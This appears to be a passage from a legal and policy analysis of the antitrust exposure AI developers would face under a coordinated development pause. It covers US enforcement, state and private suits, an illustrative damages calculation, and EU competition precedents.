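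David Sacks, an investor who advised the White House on AI in 2025, made the main case against regulation in August. He called Amodei's proposal "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that developers would wait a long time for approval and that China would gain an advantage by not accepting the same limits. Fortune (2026) reported his remarks and countered that many industries prosper under safety regulation.

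Sacks's point about China is serious, but it is at least as strong an objection to a private pause. A private pause would also leave Chinese developers free to continue, and no regulator could shorten it when they caught up. His point about queues is a criticism of slow agencies, and Congress could reduce the problem by setting deadlines after which a developer may proceed.

The larger difficulty is political. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic AI risks, and a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier to sue developers for harm, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Neither proposal has majority-party support so far.

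An exemption is easier to pass than regulation because it has sponsors in both parties, but passing it without regulation is riskier. The companies would gain the right to slow down together, but the public would gain no power to make them do it, see the terms or end the arrangement. Congress could partly address this without creating a new regulator by adopting three requirements from section 708 (official approval, a published finding and an expiry date) and setting a short deadline for the Attorney General's decision.

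## Who can still bring a case, and what it could cost

Until Congress passes an exemption, the federal government can offer developers at most a written statement that an enforcement agency does not plan to sue. The statement makes a federal enforcement case unlikely while the officials behind it stay in charge, but it does not stop customers, states or the European Commission from bringing a case.

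### What a business review letter is worth

In a business review letter, the Justice Department states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. Dina Kallay, a senior official in the Antitrust Division, reopened the program on 8 July 2026 after it had been inactive since 2021. Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, counts more than 150 letters between 1991 and 2021. The Division usually answered within three to six months, but the firm expects that answers may now take longer because the Division is short of staff.

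The Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Business Review Procedure* sets rules that would cause several problems for developers who wanted a letter about a pause:

- The Division considers only proposed conduct, so developers that have already paused cannot get a letter about the months behind them.
- A letter covers only the companies that joined in the request. If OpenAI and Anthropic applied and Google did not, Google would have no assurance.
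- Only a signed letter counts, so nothing an official said in the private talks about cryptography can serve as clearance.
- The companies must disclose everything relevant, including oral understandings. The Division may keep the documents and use them for any government purpose.
- The request and the answer go into a public file, and the supporting information follows within 30 days unless the companies show good cause for delay.

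The last rule would be especially awkward for developers who are keeping details of broken ciphers secret, though the Division can withhold material in the national interest.

The Division "remains completely free" to sue later if it comes to believe that the public interest requires it. But according to the procedure, the Division has never brought criminal charges after saying it did not intend to sue, when the companies had disclosed everything. The procedure includes no similar statement about civil suits.

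The commissioners of the Federal Trade Commission can issue a formal advisory opinion on a new or important question. They then commit not to proceed against a company for what it did in good-faith reliance on the opinion, provided that it disclosed all the facts and stops promptly if they withdraw the opinion. This is a firmer promise than the Justice Department's letter. The agency's staff can also give an opinion, but the commissioners may disregard it and sue. Developers have little chance of getting a formal opinion for a joint slowdown, given the suspicion that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, expressed in September.

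Neither document binds a court, a state or a private plaintiff. The defendants could show a jury a business review letter as evidence that they acted openly, but openness is not a defense under the per se rule.

### The 2026 inquiry into collaboration among competitors

On 23 February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC asked the public what new guidance on collaboration among competitors should cover. The guidance would replace the guidelines they withdrew in December 2024. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) lists joint licensing, algorithmic pricing, data sharing and labor among the topics. Several commenters wrote about AI safety.

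*Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* (Abbott, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal. Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, wants the agencies to announce that they will not ordinarily challenge certain kinds of joint work on AI, including research ventures, common safety-testing methods, shared ways of reporting incidents, and technical safeguards against misuse. He argues that such work can prevent harm to third parties that no single company has reason to prevent. His safe harbor would exclude "naked agreements on price, output, wages, or customer allocation" and any exchange of sensitive information that the joint work does not need.

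The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group, asked for a safe harbor that covers both the security of AI systems and their safety, including problems such as hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up). It also wants the agencies to update their 2014 statement on sharing information about cyber threats. That statement deals with technical details such as the internet addresses attackers use, while the Frontier Model Forum lists weaknesses in the models themselves, such as prompts that get around their safeguards, as a main category of information to share. Anthropic asked the government more than three years ago, in June 2023, for guidance on which joint safety work antitrust law permits.

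Neither commenter asked the agencies to protect a delay. Under Abbott's proposal, an agreed release date would fall outside the safe harbor as a naked limit on output. A shared testing threshold could fall inside or outside it. The threshold is a standard with an objective safety goal, which Abbott would protect, but a promise not to release a model that fails also limits output. If the agencies adopted his wording, developers would know that they may test together, but not whether they may agree on what to do when a model fails.

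The agencies were still revising the guidelines on 1 July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and they do not appear to have published a replacement since. In mid-November the Chamber's panel of antitrust specialists was still asking for a replacement. One member favored a business review letter on AI safety but wanted more confidence in how today's agencies would handle it.

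### A later administration

In March 2026 Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, urged antitrust enforcers to be wary of intervening in AI. "We're blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs," he said, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026), noting that their models overtake one another every week. Such competition is a good reason to leave the industry alone, but it would be a poor reason to allow a joint pause, which would stop the labs from overtaking one another.

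The next administration will have time to take a different view. Prosecutors generally have five years from the end of a conspiracy to bring criminal charges. If developers ended an unlawful pause in mid-2027, the Justice Department could still indict them until mid-2032, more than three years into the next presidential term. The department has no fixed deadline to seek an injunction against an agreement that is still in force.

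The federal government can also sue as a customer, and since 1990 it has been able to recover treble damages when it does. Federal agencies buy a good deal of AI, so a government that had asked for a pause could later seek damages for the higher prices it paid as a result. The developers would answer that their customer had proposed the restraint. Judges would probably be more sympathetic to that argument than if a private subscriber were suing.

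### State attorneys general

State attorneys general enforce the federal antitrust laws as well as their own states' laws, and they do not need the federal government's consent. In June 2019, New York and a group of other states sued to stop T-Mobile from buying Sprint. The Justice Department settled with the companies the next month and allowed the merger, but the states continued their suit. They lost in February 2020, but the companies had to go through a full trial before they could close the deal.

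The states have become more willing to act alone. The Federal Bar Association's *Antitrust Newsletter Summer 2026* (2026) describes them as "stepping into a more assertive and independent role". The Colorado Attorney General said in *2026 ABA Antitrust Spring Meeting* (2026), a March speech to antitrust lawyers, that the Justice Department's ability to enforce the antitrust laws effectively "is being destroyed". An attorney general who holds that view is unlikely to give much weight to a business review letter from the department.

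A state can claim treble damages on behalf of its residents. In a price-fixing case, federal law lets the court estimate total damages from samples, without proof of what each resident lost. Developers would argue that a delay does not fix a price and that the state therefore cannot use this method. States can also seek penalties under their own laws. California amended its antitrust statute in 2025 to allow civil penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

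An NSA official's request carries no special weight with state antitrust enforcers. A state has no duty to defend a federal agency's informal wishes, and it might have a strong reason not to if its hospitals wanted the delayed model.

### Customers, resellers and rivals

Private plaintiffs must prove both a violation and an "antitrust injury", meaning a loss that comes from the harm to competition that makes the conduct unlawful. The Supreme Court set this requirement in *Brunswick Corp. v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977). A maker of bowling equipment had taken over several failing bowling centers and kept them open, and competing centers sued for the profits they would have made if the failing ones had closed. The Court rejected the claim because increased competition had caused their loss.

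Subscribers fit this rule well. The Supreme Court held in *Reiter v. Sonotone* (1979) that consumers who overpay because of a price-fixing agreement have suffered an injury to their property. Courts also accept that a worse product at the same price can be an overcharge, which is the loss the subscribers in *Buist v. Anthropic* claim.

Many subscribers may have given up the right to sue as a group. OpenAI's consumer terms in the United States have for years required private arbitration and barred class actions. In *American Express v. Italian Colors Restaurant* (2013), the Supreme Court enforced such a clause against merchants with antitrust claims, although each merchant would have had to spend far more on expert evidence than it could win. Plaintiffs have a way around the clause if another developer's terms don't contain one. Every member of an unlawful agreement is liable for the losses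 it caused, so a Claude subscriber could sue OpenAI for an overcharge on Claude, and OpenAI is not a party to that subscription contract. An arbitration clause also generally does not bind a state that never signed it.

**Businesses that buy access to a model directly** may have the largest individual claims. Under *Hanover Shoe v. United Shoe Machinery* (1968), a company that pays a developer for access and builds a coding assistant on it can recover the whole overcharge, even if it passed the extra cost on to its users. Those users generally cannot claim federal damages. In *Illinois Brick Co. v. Illinois* (1977), the state had paid for buildings made with concrete blocks whose makers had allegedly fixed prices, but it had bought the blocks through masons and general contractors. The Supreme Court limited damages to the first buyer in the chain so that judges would not have to trace an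 overcharge through each sale.

*Illinois Brick* would exclude many people who use frontier models every day, because they reach a model through an office program, a cloud provider or their employer's software. Someone who subscribes on an iPhone may pay Apple, which passes on the developer's share. The Court treated iPhone owners as Apple's direct customers in *Apple v. Pepper* (2019), so a developer could argue that these subscribers are not its direct customers. But the rule applies only to federal damages. Most states let indirect buyers sue under state law, which the Court allowed in *California v. ARC America* (1989).

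Rivals usually gain when others hold back. A developer outside the pause, perhaps one that offers open-weight models, could win customers while the leading companies waited, and under *Brunswick* it could not sue over that. It would have a claim if the agreement also shut it out, for example if the members' safety standard led cloud providers to drop every model that had not passed a test the members controlled. Chip makers and cloud companies that lost sales because nobody was training large models would probably be too remote from the harm to sue.

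The cryptography pause is hard to fit into any of these categories. No one subscribes to Anthropic's code-breaking research, so no one overpaid for it. A security firm that would have bought an analysis of its cipher might try to sue, but it would have to show that a developer would have sold one. The realistic risk from the pause comes from public enforcers, who can seek an injunction or penalties without proving that anybody lost money.

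### One illustrative sum

Suppose the developers in an unlawful pause have 20 million US subscribers who each pay $20 a month. Suppose also that a court finds the pause lasted six months and that a subscription was worth 10 percent less than it would have been without the pause. The figures are all assumptions, and only the method comes from the law.

The subscribers pay $400 million a month, of which 10 percent is $40 million. Over six months the loss comes to $240 million, or $12 for each subscriber. The court triples it to $720 million and adds the plaintiffs' legal fees. The total depends heavily on the assumed overcharge:

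| Assumed overcharge | Loss per subscriber | Total loss | After trebling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | $2.40 | $48 million | $144 million |
| 10 percent | $12 | $240 million | $720 million |
| 25 percent | $30 | $600 million | $1.8 billion |

Each defendant is liable for the entire sum. If the smallest member of the pause has 1 million of the 20 million subscribers, its own customers lost $12 million of the $240 million total. Suppose the other members settle early for a combined $150 million. Courts triple the total loss before subtracting settlements, so the smallest company would still owe $570 million, more than 47 times what its own customers lost. It could not make the others pay part of that. In *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981), a concrete company accused of fixing prices tried to make its alleged partners pay part of any judgment, and the Supreme Court held that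 federal antitrust law gives no right to contribution.

This rule gives each defendant a reason to settle before the others do, even if it thinks it would win. It also gives a developer reason to consider who else is in a pause and how many customers they have. The NSA would owe nothing, regardless of what it had asked the developers to do.

Private plaintiffs can sometimes sue more than four years after an illegal agreement begins, despite the four-year time limit. In a price-fixing case, each sale at an inflated price can start a new four-year period for the loss on that sale. A court can also extend the period if the companies hid their agreement, which is a risk for any restraint that developers and officials arrange in private. When the federal government brings a case, the deadline for related private suits is paused until a year after that case ends.

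### What a delayed model would have been worth

To put a real figure in the overcharge column, an economist has to estimate which model each company would have released without the agreement, when, and how much more subscribers would have valued it.

Courts are fairly lenient about how precisely a plaintiff must prove the amount of its loss. In *Bigelow v. RKO Radio Pictures* (1946), film companies had conspired to keep first-run films from a Chicago cinema, and nobody could say exactly what the cinema would have earned with them. The Supreme Court let the jury make a reasonable estimate because the conspirators had created the uncertainty. A plaintiff still has to prove that there was some loss, and the estimate cannot be a guess.

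Subscription prices are a poor measure of what a better model is worth. ChatGPT's standard paid plan cost $20 a month in both 2023 and 2025, although OpenAI had replaced the model behind it several times. An economist who compared price with quality, as Feenstra did for Japanese cars, might wrongly conclude that subscribers place no value on improvement. Subscribers got the improvements without paying more because the companies were competing. A plaintiff could argue that a pause takes this benefit away, but that argument doesn't show how much the benefit is worth.

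The prices that developers charge businesses are more useful because they differ between models. A plaintiff could measure how much more businesses pay for a new model than for its predecessor and treat the difference as the value of six months' progress. But part of that difference reflects the cost of extra computing power, and the premium shrinks once a rival catches up. A plaintiff could also compare the paused companies with developers that did not pause. Chinese labs are the obvious choice, but if they copy from American models, as supporters of an exemption complain, a pause in America would slow them down too.

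The release date is just as uncertain. Developers miss their own deadlines, and some delays have lawful causes, such as reviews under the August framework, export controls or a company's own decision to shelve a model. The plaintiffs' expert has to remove the effect of every such delay from the damages estimate. In *Comcast v. Behrend* (2013), an expert for cable subscribers around Philadelphia estimated their loss at about $875 million on four theories combined. The trial judge accepted only one theory, the expert could not separate its share, and the Supreme Court held that the subscribers could not sue as a class on that basis.

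Defendants would add that a pause might improve the next model. If the companies spent the time on reliability, some subscribers may have preferred the later, safer version, and an average loss would hide the difference between those subscribers and the ones who wanted the fastest coding tool.

The estimate could be higher if the pause also delays every later model. A single postponed release harms subscribers only for the months of delay. If later models are late too, subscribers have worse models than they otherwise would until the developers make up the lost time, which can be long after the pause ends.

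The car studies suggest how far experts could disagree. Economists had prices, features and sales figures to work from, yet their highest estimate of the Japanese limit's effect on 1984 prices was nearly six times their lowest. In a trial about AI models, the experts would have worse data and clients with opposite interests. A large verdict would therefore be unlikely but hard to rule out, and companies tend to settle such cases.

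### Europe

Neither a request from an American agency nor an American exemption would protect developers in the European Union. In the *Wood Pulp* case of 1988, foreign producers had coordinated the prices they charged European buyers. Some were American members of an export association that a US statute exempts from antitrust law. The European Court of Justice held that EU competition law applied because the producers had carried out their agreement in Europe. It saw no conflict with American law, which allowed the association to fix prices but did not require it to. The same reasoning would apply to developers who relied on the Schiff and Banks bill and delayed a model for customers in the EU as well as the United States.

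Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and its list of examples includes agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". The American statute has no such list, so a plaintiff in the United States has to argue that slower research harms competition.

The European Commission, which enforces the ban alongside national authorities, can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual revenue. Customers can then sue for their actual loss, but the damages are not trebled. As in the United States, each member of a cartel is generally liable for the whole loss, but in Europe a company that pays can recover a share from the others.

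Companies have a defense when a state compelled their conduct, but the European courts have kept it narrow. *Commission and France v. Ladbroke Racing* (1997) arose from a British bookmaker's complaint about France's monopoly on off-track horse race betting. The Court of Justice held that Article 101 does not apply if national law requires the conduct or leaves companies no room to compete. If the law leaves some room to compete and the companies restrict competition themselves, they are liable.

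*Consorzio Industrie Fiammiferi* (CIF, 2003) concerned Italian match manufacturers. Italian law had made them join a consortium, which divided production among them. A German manufacturer complained that it could not get its matches into Italy. The Court held that the Italian competition authority had to set aside the law if it conflicted with EU rules. The authority could not punish the companies for what the law had forced them to do before it was set aside. It could punish them for conduct that the law had merely encouraged or made easier, but it had to take the law into account when setting the fine.

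If a developer may lawfully refuse an NSA request, the request is encouragement and would at best reduce a European fine. It is less certain how far a binding American order would protect a company, because both judgments concerned the laws of EU countries.

The closest European precedent for an industry holding back with official support is Irish beef. Ireland could slaughter far more cattle than it had. In 1998 the government and the industry commissioned a study, which recommended that the processors staying in business pay others to leave. A task force appointed by the agriculture minister supported the idea. In 2002 the ten main processors, with about 93 percent of the market, formed the Beef Industry Development Society to cut capacity by a quarter. Processors that left would close their plants and stay out of the business in Ireland for two years. The rest would pay a levy of €2 per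 animal up to their usual number and €11 per animal above it.

The Irish competition authority sued and lost in the Irish High Court. On appeal, the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice for guidance. In *Competition Authority v. Beef Industry Development Society* (2008), the Court held that the plan restricted competition by its purpose, so the authority did not have to prove that it affected the market. The processors said they were trying to rescue the industry, not to harm consumers. The Court answered that an agreement can have an unlawful purpose even if it also pursues legitimate aims. The society could still have tried to justify the plan under the treaty's exception, but it gave up the case in 2011.

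A pause among AI developers resembles the beef plan in that members would agree on how much each may do, and officials would have recommended the agreement without requiring it. An agreed charge on training runs above a certain size would discourage expansion in the same way as the plan's levy on animals above each plant's usual number.

The Commission applied the words "technical development" in its diesel-emissions decision of 8 July 2021. Engineers from Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had met regularly between 2009 and 2014 to discuss a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. They reached an understanding on the size of the tanks and how far a car could travel between refills. The Commission found that each company learned from this that the others would not clean exhaust better than the law required, even though the technology allowed it. It fined Volkswagen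 about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had reported the cartel.

This was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on a limit to technical development, with no allegation about prices or market shares. The Commission reduced the fines because the question was new, and it would be unlikely to do so again. It also told the companies which parts of their cooperation were lawful, including a common design for the tank's refill opening. By the same logic, AI developers could agree on how to run a safety test but not on how capable a model may be.

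The treaty's exception, Article 101(3), gives developers somewhat more room to defend an agreement than American law does. An agreement can stand if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place. Since 2023 the Commission's guidelines have allowed some benefits to society at large to count, if the customers who pay for an agreement are among the people who benefit. A pause that prevented an attack on Europe's payment systems might qualify, because people who subscribe to AI models also use those systems. But the companies would have to prove that the pause prevented an attack, and they would have difficulty showing that a pause covering every leading developer left substantial competition in place.

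As of 12 September 2026, nobody had asked the European Commission for clearance, and the only soft safe harbor the EU has since written for competitors' standards covers sustainability, according to The Next Web. Later that month, Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reported that the EU's top antitrust enforcer had raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies. In the same report, a senior American official was more open, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. If the European view is that competition makes AI safer, developers would have to persuade the Commission that competing less also makes it safer.
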